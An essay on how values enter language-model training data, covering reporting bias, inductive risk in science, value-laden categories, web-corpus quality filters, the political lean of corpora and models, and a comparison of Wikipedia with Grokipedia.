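A million true, neutrally worded reports of people arriving late would include no statement that people ought to be on time. But a reader who knew how people choose what to write could infer from the reports that people dislike lateness, much as Russell's alien infers tastes from vases. A reader who took the reports as a fair sample would conclude that hardly anyone arrives on time. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once made a similar mistake. It concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had information about famous people from that period.

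### Do language models correct for it?

In one test, early language models reflected the frequency of human actions less accurately than simple phrase counts did. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, then compared these estimates with raw phrase counts and with the scores that three models gave the same actions. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77.

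The models gave some probability to every action, including ones that people hardly mention, and their estimates for blinking and eating were better than the phrase counts. But they exaggerated how often rare events happen even more than the text does. BERT overestimated dying, possibly because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa, trained on web pages, overestimated being murdered or arrested. Asked to continue a story in which a man turns on a tap, one version of GPT-2 wrote that his blood "sprayed everywhere".

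Larger models have done much better, at least on colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is far more common than "yellow banana", since a writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether models inherit this bias and found that the small models of the time were no better than phrase counts at identifying typical colours. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with bigger models on 521 objects. Using phrase counts gave the most typical colour for 36.3% of the objects, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and five worked examples, gave it for 64.9%. For objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, PaLM was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 43.9% for phrase counts.

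This is possible because writers reveal ordinary facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme had already listed some of the ways. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. A model can learn from such hints that bananas are yellow even if nobody states it directly.

The correction is probably less complete where there are fewer hints. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes reporting bias as one reason it is hard to tell likely events from unlikely ones using text, and concludes from earlier studies that models only partly overcome it. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models answer factual questions more accurately when the things in question appear together more often in text. When the models were wrong, they tended to name something more familiar than the right answer.

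In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had small models estimate the chances of 500 events, of which 15% happened. The average forecast was 20% when the models had no news articles to read and 46% when they had three to five. Some of this rise may be justified, because events that attract coverage may be more likely to happen. Lu and Zhang treat it as a bias towards "yes" in models of this size, which have 7 or 8 billion weights and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The best models are very unlikely to rate murder as more common than breathing. But a model can correct for an omission only if the missing fact left some trace in the text, and much of what happens to people nobody writes about leaves none.

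### How sure is sure enough?

Reporting bias is about which events get recorded. Values can also affect whether a claim is recorded after someone has investigated it, because the evidence is almost never conclusive and an author has to decide whether it is good enough.

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientific reasoning itself involves value judgements. He didn't rely on the usual argument that scientists need values to pick their problems, since a defender of value-free science can reply that picking a problem comes before the science starts. He observed instead that scientists accept and reject hypotheses that are never completely verified, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose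 of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". A little arithmetic shows how it leads to a rule. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C_FP the harm from wrongly accepting it (a false positive), and C_FN the harm from wrongly rejecting it (a false negative). Assume that being right does no harm.

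- Accepting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Rejecting it is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_FN.

Accepting is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to accept the claim when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

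Suppose two editors are compiling handbooks of toxic chemicals. They have read the same studies of a solvent and agree that it has a 0.5 chance of being toxic. The first editor writes for hospitals and thinks missing a poison is nine times worse than raising a false alarm. She lists any chemical whose chance of being toxic is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so she includes the solvent. The second editor writes for manufacturers, who would have to abandon a useful product after a false alarm, and he thinks a false alarm is nine times worse than a missed poison. His threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, so he leaves the solvent out.

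The editors agree on the evidence, and the entry "toxic to humans" contains no praise or blame. Their handbooks differ only because they disagree about how bad it is to list a harmless solvent as toxic compared with leaving out a poisonous one. With a thousand such solvents, the first editor would list all of them, including about 500 harmless ones, while the second would list none and miss about 500 poisons. Printing whatever is more likely true than false doesn't avoid this judgment, because it sets the threshold at 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

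The rule still applies to a corpus in which every sentence is true, because somebody has to decide which sentences are true. The more strictly that person keeps out false warnings, the more true warnings will be missing.

### The rat livers

Rudner took his examples from quality control in factories, where accepting a hypothesis usually means shipping the goods. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that inductive risk arises much earlier, when scientists decide what their data are.

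Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. In 1980 the American environmental regulator had another pathologist re-examine the slides from the female rats, and in 1990 the paper industry had seven more pathologists examine them. The three examinations of the same slides gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists disagreed with one another and decided cases by majority vote.

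A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then permit too much dioxin. Calling them all malignant will count some cancers that aren't there, and companies may have to pay for needless precautions. Douglas concludes that a pathologist who can foresee these consequences should weigh them. Maine did relax its dioxin rules after the 1990 examination.

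Douglas accepts that it often helps to hide from pathologists which rats received which dose. They would then presumably misjudge treated and untreated rats at the same rate, and much of the error would cancel out. This couldn't fully work here, because the livers of the rats on the higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers.

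None of this makes it acceptable for a scientist to report a tumour because she dislikes the chemical industry. In her later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, as reasons to believe something, from an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence is enough. She rejects the direct role at this stage of research and allows the indirect one. The two roles are hard to tell apart in practice. If a scientist fears the consequences of wrongly accepting a hypothesis and so chooses a statistical model that tends to count against it, she might be prudently cautious or might be assuming her conclusion.

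Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists needn't weigh the consequences each time they accept or reject a result, because on joining a profession they commit themselves to its standards, such as dismissing a result as chance unless it passes the 5% significance test. The individual scientist is spared the judgement because the profession has already made it. A corpus of journal articles would contain thousands of applications of that convention, but hardly any discussion of whether 5% was the right figure.

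### Why not just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. They should say how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

Jeffrey argues that no single threshold for accepting a claim can suit everyone who uses it. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys does. If a scientist accepts or rejects this hypothesis once and for all, she will fail one of them. If she tells them both that it is 99% probable, each can apply their own threshold. For laws of nature, which people use for countless purposes, Jeffrey thought it was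 meaningless to speak of how bad a mistake would be.

Stating a probability solves the problem of the two handbooks. Both editors could print "0.5 probability of toxicity to humans", and the hospital and the manufacturer could each decide how to act on it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that settling on a probability of 0.5 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5, which requires a value judgement if accepting hypotheses does. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

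Rudner's objection looks weaker in a worked example. Suppose a toxicologist reports 0.5 when a better analysis would have given 0.4. The first editor, with her threshold of 0.1, still lists the solvent, and the second, with his threshold of 0.9, still leaves it out, so the error does no harm. It would matter if the toxicologist reported 0.12 when the right figure was 0.08, because the first editor would then list a solvent she should have omitted. But if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed poison as a loss of 9, her expected loss would rise only from 0.72 to 0.92. Had the toxicologist declared the solvent safe when its chance of being toxic was 0.5, her expected loss would have risen from 0.5 to 4.5. Settling on a probability may well involve a value judgement too, but a modest error in the probability usually does much less harm than a flat verdict can.

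Douglas's rat-liver example is a more serious problem for Jeffrey. The toxicologist calculated her probability from a count of tumours, after pathologists had decided which growths to count. The pathologists could have reported probabilities too, such as a 60% chance that a growth was malignant, and a statistician could have included these in the final calculation. But toxicologists also have to make an assumption about small doses. Some think there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer, while others think smaller doses only reduce the risk. An experiment with 50 rats per dose can't detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancers, and Douglas reports that a two-year study with just 200 rats costs about $3 million. There is no agreed probability for either assumption.

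Philosophers still disagree about how far careful hedging can keep value judgements out of science. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can largely avoid them by stating exactly how uncertain they are, though his proposal doesn't cover the earlier stages of research. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that Rudner's critics were right about his original argument, but repairs it by considering the form in which scientists have to report their results. For example, if a minister wants to know whether a risk is "low", "medium" or "high", someone has to decide which category a probability of 0.5 belongs in.

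Jeffrey admitted that books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability attached. Nearly all writing is like that. A pretrained language model resembles Jeffrey's ideal scientist in one way: it outputs probabilities, and pretraining rewards accurate ones regardless of what anybody would lose by a mistake. But they are probabilities of words. A model trained on the first editor's handbook learns that she lists the solvent as toxic, and she would make the same entry whether the chance of toxicity was 0.15 or 0.99. Someone who knew her threshold could infer only that the chance was above 0.1. The model might do better if other texts in the corpus discuss the underlying studies.

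### Categories that contain a judgement

Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that everyone agrees on what the hypothesis means. Even if "Unemployment reduces well-being" came with a probability, a sample size and a margin of error, it would still depend on somebody's view of what counts as well-being.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such statements mixed claims. These are empirical hypotheses about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning what is good for a person), political or aesthetic judgement. In her example, the definition of "unemployment" depends on what counts as being involuntarily out of work. Most official statistics leave out people who have stopped looking for a job. A statistician who thinks a mother is involuntarily out of work because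 she can't afford childcare will want to count her as unemployed.

An editor looking for thick terms would probably leave "unemployed" alone, since it doesn't sound like praise or blame. But the word's definition, usually given in another document, involves a judgement. National income is similar. Julian Reiss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, points out that under the usual measures a country counts as richer when people buy services than when households provide the same services for themselves.

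The number of people counted as having a mental disorder depends on how psychiatrists define "disorder." When the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973, that number fell, though the people themselves had not changed. Surveys from before and after the change could each be accurate by the definition they used.

According to Alexandrova, psychologists use three main conceptions of well-being: a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, and good functioning, which includes things like competence and close relationships. The conception a researcher chooses limits what they can find. A researcher who measures satisfaction can't find that a man who complains constantly is doing well, and one who measures feelings can't find that a tortured artist is doing well, however strongly she endorses her own life.

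The traditional remedy, which Alexandrova draws from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make the claim conditional: "If well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes reduce it." Someone who defines well-being differently can still accept this sentence. Alexandrova objects that values still enter when scientists choose which conditionals to investigate. They can't investigate them all, since some traditions hold that well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. They could adopt the community's definition, but people within a community disagree. They also can't settle the matter at the start by taking a definition from a philosopher, because the work keeps requiring new judgements, such as what counts as healthy parental involvement.

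She has shown that science needs these judgements, but the conditional sentence may still be worth having in a corpus. It no longer endorses a view of the good life, and a model can still learn from it what makes commuters dissatisfied. The choice of subject still carries values, though. If researchers have studied satisfaction a thousand times and the knowledge of God twice, a model will learn far more about satisfaction, and may treat it as the normal meaning of "well-being".

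Alexandrova would keep mixed claims, but she asks scientists to make the hidden judgements explicit, consult the people affected, and check whether a finding holds under the competing definitions. The last check would also help someone assembling a corpus. If long commutes are associated with lower well-being on all three conceptions, the choice among them hardly matters for that finding.

### Proofs, program outputs and thermometers

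A proof that there is no largest prime number is a hard case for the view that all text carries values. Mathematicians chose the axioms, and they chose to prove this because they find primes interesting. But given the axioms, each step either follows or doesn't, and a proof-checking program will give the same result regardless of who wrote the proof or what they hoped to show.

Program outputs are nearly as hard a case for the sceptic, provided we don't overstate what they establish. Suppose a court uses a program that rates how dangerous defendants are, and it prints 7 for a certain man. A log of outputs shows only that the program printed 7 for this input, which anyone can check by running it again. The claim that the man is dangerous is much larger, and it depends on what the programmer decided to count as danger.

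Thermometers rest on more assumptions. They work because a fluid expands as it warms, but early physicists couldn't check that mercury expands evenly without already having a reliable thermometer. Mercury, air and water thermometers gave different readings between freezing and boiling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the historian Hasok Chang found that physicists settled on air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. They had to assume that a thing has only one temperature at a time, but it is hard to see how that assumption favours anyone.

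These cases suggest a test: whether the recorded answer would change if someone with opposite values asked the same question using the same instrument. A proof or a thermometer reading shouldn't change, so values decide only what gets measured. The classification of a borderline growth in a rat's liver may well change, so values can alter the result. Two honest clerks will report the same unemployment rate if they apply the same definition, but may report different rates if each is free to choose the definition.

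The test works for single records, but a collection can mislead even when every record in it passes. If twenty laboratories each test a harmless chemical using the 5% standard, on average one will get a positive result by chance. If that laboratory alone publishes, the literature will contain only its accurate report of a positive result. The choice of what to record would then change what a reader concludes, even though nobody altered a measurement.

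The trouble comes from choosing what to record after seeing the results. A city council that puts its air monitors in rich districts is acting on its values, but it chooses the sites before it knows the readings. The log will be accurate for those districts, and anyone who knows where the monitors are can allow for the gaps. A newspaper editor who prints only the alarming readings has chosen by result, and readers can't recover the rest from the newspaper. Scientists do some of both. The philosopher Philip Kitcher points out that research doesn't divide neatly into choosing a question and then answering it, since at each stage researchers use what they have found to decide whether to continue.

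Automatic instruments avoid much of this because they also record the dull results. An office turnstile, for example, records people who arrive on time as well as those who arrive late. Such logs are the best candidates for data without normative content, and Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would keep measurements in a form reserved for them. But logs make up little of what people write, and they leave out most of what a system would need to know about people. A model could learn from the turnstile's log how often people are late, which it couldn't learn from counting complaints, but it would need the complaints to learn that anyone minds.

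## What do the people who assemble a corpus add?

Reporting bias affects what people write down. Developers then choose which of that writing to train a model on. They usually start with Common Crawl, an archive of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at about 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added every month. People could read only a tiny fraction of this, so developers write programs to select the text, and each program applies a standard that somebody chose.

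### One page's way into a corpus

Suppose a retired midwife in Lancashire puts up a web page of advice on feeding newborns. She writes partly in dialect, names the relevant parts of the body, and tells mothers to give their babies colostrum, the thick yellow milk produced in the first days after birth. Twelve parenting sites copy her page.

A language detector first estimates the probability that it is in English, and the developer chooses a cut-off. Google's C4 corpus, from 2020, kept only pages with a probability of at least 0.99. The Allen Institute for AI set the cut-off for its Dolma corpus at 0.5, which still removed 61.7% of web pages. A strict cut-off keeps out more text in other languages but also removes English that the detector doesn't recognise well, so the developer has to decide how much unusual English to lose for a cleaner corpus. Albalak and colleagues give African-American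 Vernacular English as an example of what can be lost, and the detector might not recognise the midwife's dialect well either.

Developers next apply blocklists and rules of thumb. For C4, Google's team deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. The developers of a later corpus, RefinedWeb, objected that such lists also catch legal and medical writing, so the midwife's page could be removed for its anatomical words. Whoever uses the list has judged that keeping out pornography is worth losing some frank writing about bodies. Other developers find toxic text with a classifier, a program that sorts documents into classes. These classifiers often show racial and linguistic bias, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Even a rule about punctuation can favor prose over verse. Google's team dropped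 lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, which would remove a good deal of poetry.

Deduplication reduces the thirteen copies of the midwife's page to one. This is technically useful because models tend to memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data, and repeats waste computing time. But it also removes the evidence that a dozen people thought the page worth passing on.

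A quality filter then scores the page, and the score determines whether the page enters the corpus. The developer also sets mixing weights, which determine how often the model trains on text from each source. Developers commonly give one weight to all web text and another to all books. If the model trains on Wikipedia three times and the rest of the web once, Wikipedia's sentences on breastfeeding count three times as much as the midwife's.

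These developers are judging which text is useful, which doesn't require an opinion about breastfeeding, and they could defend their judgement well for most steps. The order of the steps varies, and some developers leave out the quality filter. That filter involves the vaguest judgement, because "high-quality" has no agreed meaning for training text.

### What GPT-3's filter preferred

When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it trained a classifier to distinguish pages in Common Crawl from text it considered good, which consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI then used the classifier to favour pages that resembled the good examples, but kept some low-scoring pages at random.

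Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They used 240 million words of Common Crawl and 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and a public imitation of the Reddit collection. Their version correctly classified the two kinds of text 91.7% of the time.

To find out whose writing the filter rated highly, the researchers needed texts by people whose circumstances they could look up. They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data. The filter gave each article a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that it was high quality.

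Schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher on average, and so did larger schools. Each effect was small when the researchers held the others constant:

- A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county.
- An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a degree raised the average score by 1 point.
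- Doubling local house prices also raised it by 1 point.

The preference is real, but all these measures of a school's surroundings together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Subject and style explained more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. An article twice as long scored 9 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, so the midwife's "I always told my mothers" would lower her score.

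The researchers also compared the filter's scores with three human standards of good writing: truthfulness, exam marks and literary prizes. Articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about the same as articles from reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction and novels scored higher than poetry and plays, which scored below amateur fan fiction.

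Gururangan and colleagues admit that prize juries and examiners have biases too. They conclude that anyone who assembles a corpus adopts some view of whose language is worth including, and that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". Their evidence supports this, but it concerns whose writing is included. They didn't train models on the filtered and unfiltered text, so we can't learn from the study whether training a model on fewer rural newspapers changes its judgments.

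### Filters that score educational value

Developers now often use a language model to judge quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running such a large model on the whole web would cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller one to imitate its ratings. They use the smaller model to score every page and remove those below a threshold, usually 3.

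Other teams have adopted the method or the filter. *IMU-1* (2026) applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to the web text for a small language model and raised the threshold from 2.75 to 3.2 for the second stage of training. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic version. Its standard for what is educational came from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, which rated 100,000 pages.

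In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such filters respond to content or style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters showed larger rises. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a better organised page can teach more. But scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. The filter also strongly preferred some subjects, such as science, to others.

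They then asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. It still suggests that Llama scores pages higher than people do, and the small model learned from Llama's scores.

Educational value is only one possible definition of quality. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that the filter for DCLM, another popular corpus, uses the questions and answers from developers' fine-tuning data as its examples of good text, so a page passes if it reads like a chatbot's helpful reply. In an experiment on German web text, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that filtering by DCLM's definition improved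 the resulting model, while filtering by FineWeb-Edu's left it no better than no filtering.

Developers mostly settle such questions by training models and comparing their test results. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) mentions three tests on which FineWeb-Edu proved effective, all multiple-choice. By this standard, good text is whatever helps a model pass exams. That is a sensible aim for a company, but it is still a choice, and a developer who wanted a model to understand grief or village politics might keep different pages. The same paper describes a newer system that scores text for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and "professional" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates.

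The filters may matter less than their names suggest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that they help mainly by discarding the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't much resemble the good examples. If that holds generally, a loose filter mostly removes spam and garbled pages, which few people would miss. A strict filter also removes decent pages, so its bias toward certain subjects and styles has more effect.

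### Counting left and right

Researchers can measure the political slant of a filtered corpus by sampling its documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026) for three models whose developers have published their training data: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each corpus, excluding code and mathematics collections, and had two language models label each document left, right or neutral.

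| Corpus | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
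| DPO mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

About 5% of the pretraining text took a political side, and in every corpus more of it leaned left than right. The fine-tuning data had less political text but a much stronger lean.

Filtering doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lean. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four pretraining corpora, have the higher ratios. Dolmino 3, which its developers filtered most heavily, has the lowest. This is weak evidence because the corpora also differ in age and sources, but it suggests that most of the lean was already in the writing the developers started from.

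The classifier's errors limit how far we can trust the counts. On a test set of American news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may understate the lean. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right, an error that could matter more. This mistake should be much rarer in a corpus, where most neutral documents are about things like Python code. But neutral documents make up about 95% of the total, so if the classifier mislabelled just 1 in 50 of them, those errors would account for over a third of the text it labelled political.

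The classifier's instructions are also open to dispute. They list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States. This could lead the classifier to answer "left" when a writer is just using the legal name.

As a check, the researchers counted how many documents came from left- and right-leaning news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. This is less independent support than it appears, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79%, leaned left. A corpus that drew equally on every outlet would give nearly the same result.

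### Do the models share the lean?

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. For each issue they had a language model decide which sampled documents supported the policy and which opposed it. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the corpus has the stance

(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 for unanimous opposition to +1 for unanimous support. In the RefinedWeb sample, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives 348 / 968, or 0.36.

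To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in 6 wordings with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always agreed with a statement would score near +1 or −1, depending on the policy, and one whose answers were split between agreeing and disagreeing would score near 0.

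Models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training data, averaging 0.88 across seven pairs of model and training data. For Pythia, which often gave no valid answer, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already at least 0.91 before fine-tuning.

This is what one would expect if models pick up their opinions from the text, but the researchers say it doesn't prove cause. Each correlation rests on eight points, one per issue. The four pretraining corpora are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Falcon 2 would probably match Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. Evidence that models fit their own data better than other models' data would strengthen the case for cause. Anything that makes both web pages and chatbots favour protecting the environment, such as the policy's general popularity, could produce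 the same result. Settling the question requires changing the corpus and seeing whether the model changes.

The left-right scale limits what the study can detect. The classifier's instructions define left and right by American party politics, but the questions put to the models come from Europe. The scale also has no category for centrists, so their editorials count as neutral, as do nonpolitical texts such as recipes and train times.

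Text that is "neutral" in this sense can still tell people what to do. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, one of the larger groups concerned mental health support, which is full of advice on what people should do. The midwife's page would probably count as neutral too. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer division that would catch the page's normative content, sorting what a text expresses into observations, evaluations and agendas. "Colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems" is an observation, whether or not it is true. Calling colostrum dirty, as some of the mothers interviewed in India did, is an evaluation. "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns" is an agenda. A corpus that is 95% neutral by Ceron and colleagues' measure could still contain agendas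 throughout.

### Two encyclopedias that both claim to be neutral

Developers have long treated Wikipedia as a model of good text, so its slant matters more than its size would suggest. The neutrality policy behind the word changes that Recasens and colleagues collected requires more than neutral wording. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) draws on that policy to define neutrality in eight points. Among other things, a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", takes no side, separates facts from opinions, doesn't exaggerate fringe views, and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts.

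Elon Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". In October 2025 his company xAI launched a rival, Grokipedia, with articles written by its language model, Grok. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". The two encyclopedias are useful to compare because they cover many of the same subjects and are suspected of opposite biases.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia start from much the same material. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles in its first days and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles with many references, and articles whose Wikipedia editors had recently disagreed and undone each other's changes.

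The sources differ more than the subjects do. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of outlets they consider reliable or unreliable:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia was almost certain to do better when judged by its own list, and Triedman works part-time for an arm of the foundation that runs it, though he did this study independently. But the authors got a similar result using reliability scores from outside researchers. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

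The studies differ on whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited and only 2 among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which compares the mix of sources in the average article, found that Grokipedia relied less on academic work in every subject area. Both findings can be true, since a list of the most-cited sites is weak evidence of what a typical article cites.

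Differences in wording show up most clearly for politicians. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares how Wikipedia and Grokipedia describe the same act. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia says he signed the "Heartbeat Bill", in quotation marks. Grokipedia drops the quotation marks and introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 0 for the first sentence and almost 1 for the second. The added phrase may be accurate, but it describes DeWine's position in the words his own side prefers.

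They scored whole biographies in the same way, subtracting the probability that the author supports liberals from the probability that the author supports conservatives. Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, and the Democrats' average score hardly differed between the two. The pattern became clearer when they used congressional voting records to place 1,022 politicians on a scale from liberal to conservative. On both encyclopedias, more conservative politicians had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437) as on Wikipedia (0.210). The biographies of the most liberal Democrats leaned further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

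Grokipedia may therefore write about each politician somewhat as their supporters would, which isn't the same as favouring one party. As Koch and Posztos acknowledge, the classifier doesn't distinguish between taking a politician's side and describing their positions at greater length. Some of the steeper slope could therefore come from fuller description.

Vlahos and colleagues measured partiality more directly. They gave their definition of neutrality to four language models, including Grok, and had them rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia was more favourable to the economic right, and Wikipedia to politicians who support gay rights and immigration. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though only slightly.

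The size of the problem depends heavily on which model is judging. Anthropic's Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four models favored Wikipedia, but they may share a bias toward it because they were presumably all trained on it, and the researchers didn't compare the models' ratings with people's. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the instructions for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This shows that the definition didn't cause Wikipedia's advantage, but it also suggests that the models' default standard of neutrality was already much like Wikipedia's.

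### Is balance the same as having no values?

Wikipedia's policy is meant to balance different views, and so is a corpus with equal numbers of left and right documents. Some safety plans need a corpus without normative content, made of texts like railway timetables, and balancing views does not produce one. If a developer collects 5,000 left-wing editorials and adds 5,000 right-wing ones, the lean disappears, but the corpus now has 10,000 editorials about what ought to happen.

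Balance also requires someone to decide which viewpoints are "significant" and what their coverage should be proportional to. Suppose a third of the mothers in a district think colostrum is dirty, but hardly any doctors do. An article that follows the mothers would give this view a third of its space, while one that follows the doctors would give it a line. The second is surely better medical advice, but a system trying to learn what people in the district value, as Russell would want, might learn more from the first. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal because giving every opinion the same chance would include apologies for Nazism. They would rather have developers document what is in a corpus than pretend it is neutral.

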